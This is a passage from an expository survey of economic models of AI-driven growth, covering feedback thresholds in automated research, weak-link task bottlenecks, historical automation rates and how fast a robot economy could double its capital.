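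In software, the threshold is also a λ/β ratio of 1. Doubling software's efficiency allows twice as many AI researchers to run on the same chips, without any rise in output. If λ exceeds β, the additional researchers more than make up for the increasing difficulty of finding ideas, and software improves ever faster. The best available estimates of the ratio are therefore close to the threshold.

### Sectors that feed one another

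*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines these fields in one model with two loops. In the technological loop, better chips and better software each increase the supply of AI workers, who then do research in every field. In the economic loop, AI workers raise output, which pays for more research. Growth becomes "explosive", meaning that it accelerates without limit, if the two loops together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas.

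The emphasis changed between drafts. Slides from April 2025, titled *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?*, open with Leopold Aschenbrenner's claim that automating AI research is enough to start intense feedback. The January 2026 draft, *When Does Automating Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, drops "AI" from the title and stresses how research in one sector helps research in others. The National Bureau of Economic Research version, issued that April, restores "AI" and gives the economic loop equal emphasis.

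A stripped-down model with the values in the table shows how the sectors combine. Suppose that AI does a fraction f of the work people now do in every sector, and that the number of AI workers depends on software efficiency, chip efficiency and spending on chips. If the number of AI workers rises by 1 percent, research effort rises by f percent. In the long run this has three effects:

- Chip efficiency rises by 5f percent.
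- Software efficiency rises by f percent.
- Output, and spending on chips with it, rises by 1.5f percent, of which f comes from AI workers producing goods and 0.5f from research that raises TFP.

These add up to 7.5f percent more AI workers. If 7.5f is above 1, each round of growth causes a larger one. The threshold is therefore f = 13.3 percent.

Davidson and colleagues get almost the same number from their full calibration, which uses estimates by Bloom's group and by Anson Ho and colleagues. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column about the paper, they report a threshold of 13 percent if AI does the same share of tasks in every sector. Below the threshold, growth settles at a higher steady rate if population grows. In the stripped-down model, that rate rises slowly at first and then very steeply:

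| Share of tasks that AI does | Long-run growth, as a multiple of growth without AI |
|---|---|
| 5 percent | 1.5 |
| 8 percent | 2.3 |
| 10 percent | 3.6 |
| 12 percent | 8.8 |
| 13 percent | 35 |

In their own calibration, 8 percent is enough to double growth.

Two thirds of the feedback in the stripped-down model comes from chips. A task in chip research therefore counts five times as much as a task in making goods, and about ten times as much in the calibration by Davidson and colleagues. The low threshold depends heavily on the return to chip research. If λ/β for chips were 1 instead of 5, the threshold would rise from 13 to 29 percent.

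Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?*, an earlier and less formal treatment, gives a similar ranking. It puts the odds of sustaining accelerating progress at about 50 percent for the software loop alone, 65 percent for better chip technology and 80 percent for producing more chips. It supports these judgments only with qualitative explanations.

### The six-year scenario

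Davidson and colleagues also simulate an economy in which AI does all software research and 5 percent of tasks elsewhere. Simulated output becomes infinite within six years, which is best read as growth becoming too fast for the model to describe.

In the stripped-down model, automating all software research contributes exactly 1 to the sum, which puts the economy on the threshold. The 5 percent automation elsewhere adds about 0.3, which takes the economy over it.

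According to the same column, output may take many decades to become infinite if feedback is only slightly stronger than the threshold. This is compatible with the six-year scenario because the time also depends on the initial growth rate. If growth starts at 2 percent a year and ε is 0.1, the feedback formula implies that growth takes 250 years to reach 4 percent and output becomes infinite after 500. If the same feedback applies to something that already triples every year, as software efficiency does by the estimate above, the formula reaches infinity in nine years. Much of the speed in the six-year scenario probably comes from this fast start, because the simulation is calibrated to recent trends in AI progress.

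As with robots, crossing the threshold could therefore go unnoticed for decades or change the economy within a few years, depending on which feedback loop drives growth.

Davidson and colleagues call the six-year calculation an illustrative, back-of-the-envelope calibration. It assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between tasks, so abundant AI work in some tasks can make up for scarce human work in others. They believe that scarce human work is an important bottleneck in reality, but show that growth can still explode if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. The 13 percent figure rests on the same assumption, so it is better read as evidence that the threshold could be low than as a measurement of it.

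### Experiments that have to wait for each other

All these models assume that enough researchers can make technology advance at any speed. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) thinks this is implausible. No number of engineers will double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements, usually several times.

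AI research has the same problem. Some calculations in a training run need the results of earlier ones, so more chips allow more runs at once but don't shorten each run. Researchers also have to divide up the work, learn from each other's results and fit them together. AI researchers should find this easier than human ones do, since new copies can start with everything the old ones know. But the copies also think alike, and Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

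He therefore adds a ceiling on how many researchers can work usefully at the same time, which better tools raise. If the ceiling rises as fast as research inputs, the usual condition holds. If it rises more slowly, growth may still explode, but later, or it may settle at a higher steady rate. In the worked example with full automation, a 1 percent improvement in technology produced 20 percent more research, when 3 percent more was needed to keep growth steady. If only 5 percent more researchers could work usefully, ε would fall from 17 to 2. If only 3 percent more could, growth would be steady.

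There is little historical evidence on how fast the ceiling rises, because research inputs were scarce enough that the ceiling rarely mattered. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed time, to find the group size at which extra agents stop helping.

Even if there is no ceiling, past data don't determine how fast growth would accelerate, because the estimates give the ratio λ/β but not λ or β separately. The data fit λ = 1 and β = 3 as well as they fit λ = 0.1 and β = 0.3. Both pairs satisfy the condition for hyperbolic growth in the example with full automation, but ε is 17 for the first pair and 1.7 for the second, so the acceleration is ten times weaker with the second. In the extreme case where both parameters are zero, adding researchers doesn't speed up progress at all. Some economists hold roughly that view, because growth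 has been steady for a century while the number of researchers has multiplied.

### Data and computing power

Research may also need more than thinking and simulated experiments. Trammell and Korinek point out that much progress comes from doing things, such as running factories or treating patients, and that the resulting information may be a gross complement to research. AI models improved rapidly partly because developers could use the text that people had already put on the internet. If further progress requires records of what people learn at work, the size of the economy will limit research, however many virtual researchers there are. Software could then no longer accelerate by itself, since better software would help research only to the extent that it raised output.

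Computing power may be a similar limit. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence from Hans Gundlach and others that new algorithms have mostly helped large models. In the extreme case, an algorithm is useless until developers have enough computing power to use it, so automated researchers who invented ten years' worth of algorithms would still have to wait for the chips. But developers may have looked for algorithms that suit large models because they expected to have more chips each year. If chips became scarce, researchers might find other kinds of improvement.

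### Whether anyone would pay for the research

A company pays for research because it expects to profit from the result until a competitor improves on it. If an improvement costs $10 million and earns $2 million a year, the company has to stay ahead for five years to break even. If competitors with automated laboratories overtake it after one year, it loses $8 million and would have done better not to invest. Economists call this creative destruction, and in some of their models it limits growth even when there are plenty of researchers.

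Trammell and Korinek note that in many of these models, capital is already the only input to research, and growth is still steady. In an appendix, Aghion and colleagues give a case in which automating part of research slows growth. In that case, innovation takes two stages, and AI speeds up only one. This shortens the time during which success in the other stage earns a profit, so people invest less in that stage.

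The argument is weaker if automation makes research much cheaper. If the improvement costs $1 million, one year's lead is enough. It is also weaker for a company that repeatedly improves its own products, since each improvement replaces one it already owns. Trammell adds that AI researchers, unlike human ones, presumably won't leave to found competitors, and that in some growth models this would speed up technological progress tremendously. Creative destruction therefore seems more likely to affect who does the research than to prevent an acceleration altogether.

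### How strong the feedback is now

Cunningham and colleagues try to measure whether AI research has already crossed the threshold. They ask whether progress would accelerate by itself if the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stopped growing.

They measure AI capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. When the efficiency of algorithms triples, the score rises by about 7 points. If the return to research is 1, efficiency can triple again at the same speed only if research effort has also tripled. To keep up the pace, a 7-point rise must therefore triple research effort, an increase of about 15 percent per point.

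To estimate the actual figure, they compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Early studies found no clear benefit from AI in software engineering. More recently, Anthropic staff reported that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 percent per point, well below the 15 percent threshold. Reaching it would have required a nearly twelvefold gain.

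The fourfold figure is probably too high, since it comes from people's impressions of their own work. A METR survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Even a doubling over 16 points is only 4 percent per point. Research also needs computing power for experiments, so making staff four times as productive doesn't quadruple research.

The threshold itself is just as uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates of how fast algorithms improve, but use only one in the calculation. The others give very different thresholds if research inputs triple each year in every case:

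| Yearly improvement in algorithms | Return to research | Necessary gain in research effort per point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (small models) | 0.4 | 42 percent |
| 2.5-fold (largest models) | 0.8 | 18 percent |
| 3-fold (the estimate they use) | 1.0 | 15 percent |
| 3.5-fold | 1.1 | 13 percent |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7 percent |

The last two rows cover all of AI development, while the first three cover only the initial stage of training. Under the highest estimate, a gain of 9 percent a point would already exceed the threshold, but a gain of 4 percent would not. However, research inputs may now be growing faster than threefold, which would imply a lower return. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing that runs AI coding tools had grown 100-fold in six months.

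An average over 16 points also hides any recent change. If the gain went from twofold to fourfold during the last four points, those points were worth 17 percent each. Nobody has published the data to check this, but Tom Cunningham and colleagues think the effect of each point is rising. In a 2026 note for METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, Cunningham and Parker Whitfill call the calibration very loose and a first draft, and say they can't rule out a substantial acceleration. The calculation is therefore weak evidence that the feedback isn't yet self-sustaining, and almost no evidence about whether it will be next year.

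An acceleration could also stop soon after it starts. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares AI agents to robots that help pick the low-hanging apples. If two processes each use half the computing power in training and AI can improve only one, overall efficiency can at most double, even if that process no longer needs any computing power.

The effect on economic growth is less certain still. AI may become very good at improving algorithms, because a computer can check the results quickly, but improve slowly at work that takes months to judge. Cunningham and colleagues think an acceleration confined to easily checked tasks is more likely in the near term than a general one. Mathematics and software could then advance very fast while most of the economy grew at its usual rate.

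## The view that tasks machines cannot do limit the acceleration

Very fast progress in mathematics and software adds little to total output if the rest of the economy can't make use of it. In task models, production combines many kinds of work that are poor substitutes for one another. Work that only people can do then limits growth, however good machines become at everything else.

### Why the last tasks matter most

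The CES function from earlier, applied to tasks, is

Y = [Σ a_i · Y_i^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

where Y_i is the output of task i, a_i is its weight and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. If σ is 0.5, this becomes

Y = 1 / Σ(a_i / Y_i)

Suppose all tasks have equal weight, the weights add up to 1, and each task has an output of 1, so that total output is 1. If half the tasks reach unlimited output, their terms drop out of the sum, leaving 0.5. Total output is the reciprocal of the sum, so it only doubles. If 90 percent of tasks reach unlimited output, total output rises tenfold. Going from 90 to 95 percent doubles it again, and so does going from 98 to 99. The last few tasks therefore matter as much as the first half, and total output stays limited as long as any task is left to humans.

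Economists call such tasks weak links. Kremer formalized the idea in his 1993 O-ring theory, which he named after the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, apply the idea to shares of GDP. If tasks that account for a share s of GDP suddenly have unlimited output, and nothing else changes, total output rises by a factor of

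(1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

| Share of GDP with unlimited output | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percent (software) | 1.005 | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| One third | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| One half | 1.19 | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
| 90 percent | 1.8 | 2.7 | 10 | 1,000 |

In one calculation, the elasticity is 0.3 and cognitive work earns a third of GDP, so unlimited cognitive work would raise output by less than a fifth. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) reports a later calculation by Charles Jones, in which cognitive work makes up half of all inputs and the gain is 19 percent. Those figures imply an elasticity of 0.2.

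The choice of elasticity therefore matters greatly. Jones and Tonetti cite a meta-analysis that puts the average elasticity between capital and labour at 0.3, and individual studies with estimates between 0.4 and 0.7. They treat these figures as upper limits for σ, because the estimates also capture firms moving tasks from people to machines when wages change. They also note that computers' share of US income fell from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent, although computing power grew enormously. This is what one would expect if other tasks are poor substitutes for computing. But all this evidence comes from ordinary price changes, and nobody has observed an economy in which a third of all work became free.

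The formula also treats displaced workers as idle. If everyone who did cognitive work moved to the remaining human jobs and did them equally well, the gain at σ = 0.3 would be 48 percent instead of 19 percent.

### When capital becomes the scarce input

Machines could produce unlimited output only if there were an unlimited number of them. Korinek and Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) examines what happens when automation advances faster than the supply of capital grows.

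Let b be the share of tasks that machines can do, and measure capital so that one unit does the work of one person. If machines do all the tasks they can, each of those tasks gets K/b units of capital, while each remaining task gets L/(1−b) workers. Labour is the scarce input as long as

K/b ≥ L/(1−b)

If b rises past this point, there are too few machines for the tasks they could do, so people do some of them too. Workers and machines are then interchangeable at the margin and earn the same, and output depends only on their sum, K + L.

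Here is an example with σ = 0.5, TFP of 1 and three units of capital per worker:

| Share of tasks machines can do | Output per worker | Wage | Return on a unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 percent | 1.9 | 1.8 | 0.04 |
| 50 percent | 3.0 | 2.3 | 0.25 |
| 70 percent | 3.9 | 1.4 | 0.85 |
| 75 percent | 4.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 90 percent | 4.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Automation raises wages at first because people concentrate on fewer tasks. The wage peaks when machines can do half the tasks. Above 75 percent, further automation adds nothing to output until there is more capital. With ten times as much capital and machines able to do 90 percent of tasks, output per worker would be 27 and the wage 7.3.

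Korinek and Suh rank tasks by complexity and assume that machines take over the simpler ones first. If people can do tasks of unlimited complexity and automation is slow enough, wages can rise forever. If there is a most complex task that people can do, machines eventually become able to do it too, and wages collapse to the return on a machine. Korinek and Suh simulate this second case with full automation after 20 years and after 5. Output grows much faster than it would if automation continued at its usual pace, but wages start to fall before machines can do everything, because capital accumulates too slowly to keep pace with automation. Scarce natural resources would make the fall worse, while automated research could raise wages again by raising productivity.

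### How much past growth came from automation

Jones and Tonetti estimate how automation contributed to growth in the United States. They use official figures for private business from 1950 to 2023, for agriculture from 1950 to 2021, and for four industries from 1987 to 2017.

No statistical office records what share of tasks machines do, so Jones and Tonetti used OpenAI's Deep Research, a tool that searches and summarizes sources, to list the essential tasks in each sector and estimate how automated each one was in each decade. By these estimates, machines did 33 percent of tasks in private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. Machines therefore took over about 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year, which Jones and Tonetti call the automation rate, x.

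When people concentrate on fewer tasks, each task gets more labour. This raises economy-wide labour productivity by x/(1−σ), or 2.4 percent a year, even if nobody gets better at any task. Labour productivity, adjusted for changes in labour's share of income, grew by 2.3 percent a year. That leaves about −0.1 percent for people getting better at their tasks and every other source of TFP growth.

In the model, TFP growth equals this remainder plus the product of capital's share of income and the gap between how fast machines and people improve. With TFP growth of 1.2 percent and a capital share of 0.35, machines must have improved about 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people.

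A firm replaces a worker with a machine when the two cost the same, so the switch adds nothing to productivity at first. Productivity rises later because the machine keeps improving while the worker does not. Jones and Tonetti therefore ask how much growth would have been lost if machines had kept improving but had never taken over another task.

| Sector | TFP growth per year | Automation rate | Machines' lead over people, at least | TFP growth lost without new automation, at least |
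|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private business, from 1950 | 1.2 percent | 1.7 percent | 3.6 points | 87 percent |
| Agriculture, from 1950 | 3.3 percent | 2.0 percent | 3.2 points | 28 percent |
| Computers, from 1987 | 12.8 percent | 4.2 percent | 9.5 points | 20 percent |
| Motor vehicles, from 1987 | 1.7 percent | 2.4 percent | 5.5 points | 57 percent |
| Retail trade, from 1987 | 1.7 percent | 1.6 percent | 8.5 points | 50 percent |
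| Software, from 1987 | 1.8 percent | 3.2 percent | 3.8 points | 50 percent |

In private business, the tasks that machines already did in 1950 would have become so cheap that capital's share of income fell almost to zero. Further improvements in those machines would then hardly have mattered.

The "at least" in the table depends on the assumption that machines tend to take over the tasks for which human labour is most expensive. Jones and Tonetti defend this assumption with Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks people find hard, such as chess, are often easy for machines, and vice versa.

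The bigger weakness is the chatbot's estimates. If the true automation rate were half what it estimated, machines' lead in private business would shrink from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and most of the result would disappear. Changing the elasticity matters less, since freezing automation would still remove 57 percent of TFP growth at σ = 0.1. Jones and Tonetti call their numbers preliminary and plan to repeat the exercise many times to see how much the estimates vary.

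### Two simulated futures

They then add research to the model. The economy uses output to produce new ideas, which improve machines more than they improve people. Better machines take over more tasks in production and research. In one simulation, automation continues as it has in private business, and in the other, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry.

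The newest figures are in the May 2026 slides for Charles Jones's *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026). If past patterns continue, growth rises from 2 percent a year to about 3 percent late in this century, and average income in 2060 is only about 15 percent above its old trend. In the fast simulation, growth reaches 7.3 percent by 2030 and 13 percent by 2040. In the paper's draft from about a month earlier, the 2040 figure was 9.6 percent. According to Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a later draft also lowers the elasticity to 0.2.

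The fast simulation starts in 2020 with growth of 4.7 percent, more than twice the actual trend, so its dates can't be taken literally. Jones and Tonetti regard the two simulations as extremes and expect an outcome between them.

Each simulation has three versions, with different assumptions about the last tasks. If 3 percent of tasks can never be automated, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people improve, assumed to be 0.5 percent a year. If machines can do everything, growth explodes. In the third version, the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it. If automation continues at its past pace, the three growth paths are indistinguishable for about 75 years.

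In the third case, there is a threshold like those in the models of automated research. Jones and Tonetti measure the strength of the feedback between ideas and automation by a number Φ, which is approximately

Φ = (people's improvement + x/(1−σ)) / (growth of output)

If Φ is above 1, growth accelerates without limit. If it is below 1, growth settles at Φn/(1−Φ), where n is population growth. The estimate of Φ for private business is 0.95, which implies long-run growth of 19 percent a year if the population grows 1 percent a year. For the computer industry, the estimate is about 2.

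The slow simulation is therefore slow mainly because it starts far from its long-run state. It is also very close to the threshold. By the approximate formula, raising the automation rate from 1.7 to 2 percent would put Φ at about 1.1, and growth would eventually explode. But if population stopped growing, a Φ of 0.95 would give no long-run growth. The chatbot's estimates aren't nearly accurate enough to distinguish between these outcomes.

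### Work that growth can do without

Jones and Tonetti's examples of tasks that people may keep doing for decades include caring for a confused patient with dementia at night, rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten and playing professional sport. When the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is below 1, every task in their model is essential, so unlimited growth would require unlimited output from every task, including these.

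Restrepo avoids this by dividing work into bottleneck and supplementary tasks, a distinction that *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) restates. A task is a bottleneck if output can grow without limit only when the amount of that task, or the value of a little more of it, also grows without limit. All other tasks are supplementary. Football, for example, is supplementary if an extra match never becomes worth more than some fixed amount, however rich the economy gets. The economy can then grow without more football.

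In Restrepo's model, machines can do any task with enough computing power. As computing power expands, they take over all the bottleneck work, because that work keeps rising in value until it is worth automating.

*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* changes the model's assumption about computing power by considering physical bottleneck tasks that would take an infinite amount of it. If there is even one such task, people will go on doing it however many computers there are. A claim that some jobs will always need people is therefore an argument against explosive growth only if those jobs are bottlenecks. Electrical wiring is probably a bottleneck, since new factories need it, but sport probably isn't.

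### Why past automation didn't speed up growth

In *The Great Inflection*, Tamay Besiroglu and the economist Matt Clancy debated in 2023 whether AI able to do most or all human tasks would bring explosive growth. They defined explosive growth as at least ten times the past century's rate, or about 20 percent a year, for a decade or more. Besiroglu put the chance at 65 percent and Clancy at 10 to 20 percent.

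Clancy's main argument is that US income per head has kept growing by about 2 percent a year even though machines have been taking over human work for more than a century. He explains this with a simple model based on the work of Aghion and colleagues. Suppose inventing new technology takes many tasks, none of which researchers can skip, and each needs 1 percent more hours every year because ideas get harder to find. If machines take over 1 percent of the tasks each year, the people they free can supply the extra hours, and growth stays constant. Growth would become explosive only if automation were much faster or complete.

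Besiroglu replied that bottlenecks reduce the value of extra machines without eliminating it. If AI did 75 percent of tasks, he thought, ten times as many digital workers might have the same effect as doubling all human inputs. If those tasks account for 75 percent of costs and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, three times as many would be enough to double output. At an elasticity of 0.3, even an unlimited number would raise output by only 81 percent.

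But Besiroglu also counted the people who move to the remaining tasks, which makes his case much stronger. Suppose people do every task at first and all tasks carry equal weight. If machines then supply unlimited output in 75 percent of the tasks and everyone moves to the rest, output rises 16-fold at an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 and about sevenfold at 0.3. His own estimate was a rise of one or two orders of magnitude.

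A sevenfold rise adds about 10 percent a year to growth if it takes 20 years, and 2 percent a year if it takes a century. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines took over 72 percent of the remaining human tasks between 1950 and 2023, which is close to the slower pace. Both sides can therefore accept the same model while Clancy expects automation to continue at roughly its old pace and Besiroglu expects it to take decades at most.

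Besiroglu argued that earlier machines each replaced a small part of production, and firms had to reorganize at great expense to use them. A system with general abilities could take over many tasks at once, he said, and investment can quickly expand the computing power it needs. He also expected rising prices in the bottleneck industries to attract investment in automating them. Clancy answered that this incentive has always existed, yet economic growth hasn't accelerated even as wages and research spending have risen.

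Clancy's record is good evidence that bottlenecks can keep automation at the historical pace from accelerating growth. It is much weaker evidence about the effects of AI if AI can learn new tasks without anyone redesigning it. Besiroglu's case assumes that this ability will extend from cognitive to physical work. Bayesian Investor, a commentator on Jones and Tonetti's model, assumes the same. He expects robots to match people at general labour around 2030 and the economy to grow by at least 30 percent a year by 2040. He thinks the elasticity between human and machine tasks will stop mattering once robots match people, because the remaining weak links will be things like energy. That follows if robots reach that level on his schedule, but his evidence for the date comes mostly from AI's progress on cognitive tests.

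### Whether demand moves towards human work

Growth could also stay moderate because people want to buy human work. Samuel Hammond's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), written for the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, gives the example of baristas. Machines can already pour coffee, but baristas in Washington, DC, earn about $17 an hour, while the average wage in India is $2 to $3. Customers in a rich city can afford to pay a person to pour their coffee.

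Suppose that the output of machines grows by 30 percent a year and human services by 1 percent. If people spend half their money on each, total output grows by about 15 percent. If they spend 90 percent on human services, it grows by about 4 percent. Supplementary work in Restrepo's sense could therefore slow the growth of measured GDP, even though it can't stop machines from producing more. But this would happen only if people spent nearly all their additional income on each other's time, and the owners of machines consumed theirs instead of investing it in more machines.

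Hammond thinks owners would have little choice but to consume some of their income, because if they put it all into more machines, production would outrun consumption and profits would collapse. That is a danger if they build factories for goods nobody will buy. But investment is also part of GDP, and an economy can spend a large share of its output on machines for many years if people expect to use the results later. His argument is therefore a better reason to think such a boom could not last indefinitely than to think it could not happen.

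His other objections concern the models that Besiroglu and Ege Erdil used:

- Small changes in an exponent can turn growth that fades into growth that becomes infinite. Besiroglu and Erdil's result also depends on the return to research, which Hammond expects to fall towards zero if the number of AI researchers explodes.
- Increasing returns in one industry needn't carry over to the whole economy. A pizzeria that gets better as it grows eventually faces customers who would rather have hamburgers, and ideas for making pizza may not help with those.
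- If TFP rises by a constant amount each year, as Philippon argues, AI might raise that amount without starting an endless acceleration.

Predictions of infinite output are sensitive to exponents, which is a good reason to distrust them. Several decades of very fast growth don't require an exponent above any particular value, so this sensitivity is a weaker argument against them. Hammond expects AI to speed up growth, perhaps dramatically, but finds it hard to imagine sustained growth of 30 percent a year.

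### How fast automation would have to be

Automation can offset the drag from weak links if it is fast enough, as Davidson and colleagues also find in their model of research. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models machines that improve by gathering data. In that model, the spread of automation to new tasks outweighs the falling value of tasks already automated, so capital's share of income rises even though tasks substitute poorly for one another.

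In Jones and Tonetti's formula, output per worker grows at about x/(1−σ) while labour's share of income is stable and people don't get better at their tasks. For growth of 30 percent a year at σ = 0.3, machines would have to take over about 17 percent of the remaining human tasks each year. The number of human tasks would then halve roughly every four years, compared with every 41 years at the past rate.

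Such a pace could raise output enormously even if machines could never do some tasks. If people did 19 percent of tasks at the start, as in the 2023 estimate, and 3 percent could never be automated, growth of 30 percent a year would last for ten years and multiply output by 14 before slowing. The stock of machines would have to grow about as fast as output during those years, or capital would become the scarce input, as in Korinek and Suh's model.

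## How fast growth would rise after the threshold, and what would show it coming

People who predict a sudden takeoff may mean that growth jumps at the threshold, that the rise takes only a few years, or that nobody sees it coming. Any of these can be true without the others. In Hansen and Prescott's simulation, output looks normal until the first factory opens, but the switch then takes three generations. Robots that get a little cheaper every year would give decades of warning, even if growth rose quickly once they became profitable to use.

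### Whether growth jumps at the threshold

In Trammell and Korinek's robot model, growth starts from its old rate at the threshold rather than jumping, because the first robot worth building earns only as much as other equipment. This assumes that robots approach the threshold gradually, as wages rise or costs fall. If robot bodies are already cheap and lack only the intelligence to do the work, a single advance in AI could carry them far past the threshold.

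*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) describes such a case. Binder supposes that AI can do all the cognitive work people do, and argues that it could then operate machinery too. A humanoid robot needs roughly the same kinds of parts as a car, so he expects one to cost tens of thousands of dollars in mass production. At $30,000, a robot working around the clock in place of $30-an-hour labor would pay for itself in six weeks. It would work as many hours as 4.4 full-time employees, so replacing each one would cost about $7,000. In the earlier example, which had a similar wage, robots were worth building at up to $600,000 per worker replaced.

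With robots that cheap, the robot model implies that output would rise nearly sevenfold immediately. This result depends on the assumption that owners can turn existing factories into robots instantly and at no cost. In reality, people would have to build the robots and the factories that make them, so the rise would take time however profitable robots were.

### How quickly machines can build machines

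Suppose that the machines in an economy can build R new machines a year for each one that exists. If owners put a fraction s of output into new machines and a fraction δ of the stock wears out each year, the stock grows at the rate

g = sR − δ

With R at 0.84, δ at 0.05 and all output reinvested, g is 0.79 a year. At that rate, compounded continuously, the stock doubles every ten and a half months.

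These numbers match an estimate in *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), a series of posts that uses the same kind of model as Binder's article. It combines 2017 US input-output tables, which record what each of 398 industries buys from the others, with data on the equipment each industry uses and how fast it wears out. It then calculates the fastest rate at which all the industries could grow together, a method that goes back to John von Neumann. It assumes that machines do all the work but production methods otherwise stay the same.

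Each row of the table adds something to the row above it:

| What the calculation includes | Doubling time, factories keep present hours | Doubling time, factories run day and night |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 1.1 years | 0.8 years |
| The cost of robots and computers | 1.2 years | 0.9 years |
| Costlier mining and energy | 1.4 years | 1.0 year |
| Delivery and construction times | 1.5 years | 1.2 years |
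| Consumption | 3.0 years | 2.2 years |

The cost of robots and computers hardly slows growth, because they make up a small part of the capital that industry needs. Even if they cost ten times as much as assumed, the growth rate for factories running day and night falls only from 0.79 to 0.46.

Construction time matters more. If new capital starts working after a delay of τ years, the growth rate becomes

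g = sR · e^(−gτ) − δ

A delay lowers growth more when everything else is growing fast. In both this formula and the posts, a half-year delay on all capital lowers growth from 0.79 to 0.58. A later instalment of *The AI Industrial Explosion* sets the delay separately for each industry and gets 0.68. With best practice, a large factory today takes about six months to build, but most take one to two years.

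Energy is the other large constraint. Building the capital for an economy four times the present size would largely exhaust the world's oil. Replacing fossil fuels with solar power and four hours of battery storage, at the costs projected for 2030, would lower the rate from 0.79 to 0.45, and replacing them with nuclear power would lower it to 0.50.

The last row of the table corresponds to growth of about 26 percent a year if factories keep their present hours and 38 percent if they run day and night, on either side of Davidson's 30 percent cutoff for explosive growth. These rates are for physical output. Binder doesn't convert them into GDP growth because the prices used in the conversion would change drastically.

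The calculation is good evidence that equipment wouldn't hold growth to a few percent a year if machines could do all industrial work cheaply. It is weaker evidence for a doubling every year or two. Each of the 398 industries is a broad average that may include products that take much longer to expand, such as the machines that make advanced chips. As for tasks that machines can't do, Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers. That assumes nearly everyone could move to the remaining tasks and do them well.

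### The first doubling is the slowest

In an economy growing at the maximum rate, machinery would account for 17 percent of output instead of today's 1 percent, primary metals for 7 percent instead of 0.6 percent, and construction for 20 percent instead of 5 percent. Today's economy has too few factories that make the machinery and materials for new factories, and building them takes years.

The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates how quickly output could double. It assumes a planner who directs investment among 71 industries and holds consumption at today's level. It tracks the output of utilities, since everything needs energy and energy supply is slow to expand. If factories keep their present hours, utility output doubles after 4.3 years and again 1.9 years later. Running factories day and night shortens these doubling times to 2.4 and 1.4 years.

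The first doubling takes longer under more realistic assumptions. If half of output goes into investment and new capital takes half a year to start working, it takes 4.3 years, even with factories running day and night. With 30 percent invested and a one-year delay, it takes 6.7 years. Investing more than about 70 percent of output doesn't help, because the industries that make capital goods can't expand any faster.

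A simpler calculation shows why the amount invested at the start matters so little. Suppose investors put a fraction f of GDP each year into a separate, fully automated economy that reinvests everything and grows at the rate g. If producing a dollar of yearly output takes k dollars of capital, the new economy becomes as large as the old one after

ln(1 + gk/f) / g

years. The posts put this at about five years if f is 13 percent, roughly what Americans now invest in physical capital. If f is only 0.1 percent, it takes about twelve.

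So even if machines learned to do every job tomorrow and a planner directed all investment, energy output couldn't double within two years using present methods. A real economy would probably be slower at first, since investors have to believe in the opportunity before they fund it. A few years of delay in adopting AI could double the time growth takes to rise. Binder calls such a delay a rounding error because nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050, which is fair if the question is whether fast growth eventually happens.

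### Saving and the cost of hurrying

How much people would reinvest is the least certain part of these estimates. In the standard theory of saving, the share they reinvest when returns are very high is about 1/η, where η is the percentage by which the value of an additional dollar falls when consumption rises by 1 percent. Estimates of η range from about 1 to 2, which implies that people would reinvest between half and all of output, compared with the 18 percent of GDP that Americans invest now.

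Rivalry between countries might raise saving. If two countries of equal size could both grow at 0.8 a year and one reinvested everything while the other reinvested half, the first would produce about twice as much after two years. New consumer goods, or fear that the future might not come, would lower saving. According to the posts, there is no good reason to trust any particular model of saving in such an economy. But Trammell and Korinek show that if machines keep improving and η stays constant, saving can't fall quickly enough to stop growth from accelerating.

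Hurrying is also expensive. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a simulator of AI and the economy, includes this as an adjustment cost. To add an amount i to a capital stock of K, the economy has to spend

i + a · i² / (2K)

where a is roughly the number of years in which the stock could double without serious trouble. If a is 2, adding 7 percent to the stock costs 7 percent more than the capital itself, but doubling the stock within a year costs twice as much. In the machine economy with R at 0.84, setting a at 2 would reduce growth from 0.79 to 0.49, and setting it at 10 would reduce it to 0.27. Nobody knows the right value, because no economy has tried to expand its capital this fast.

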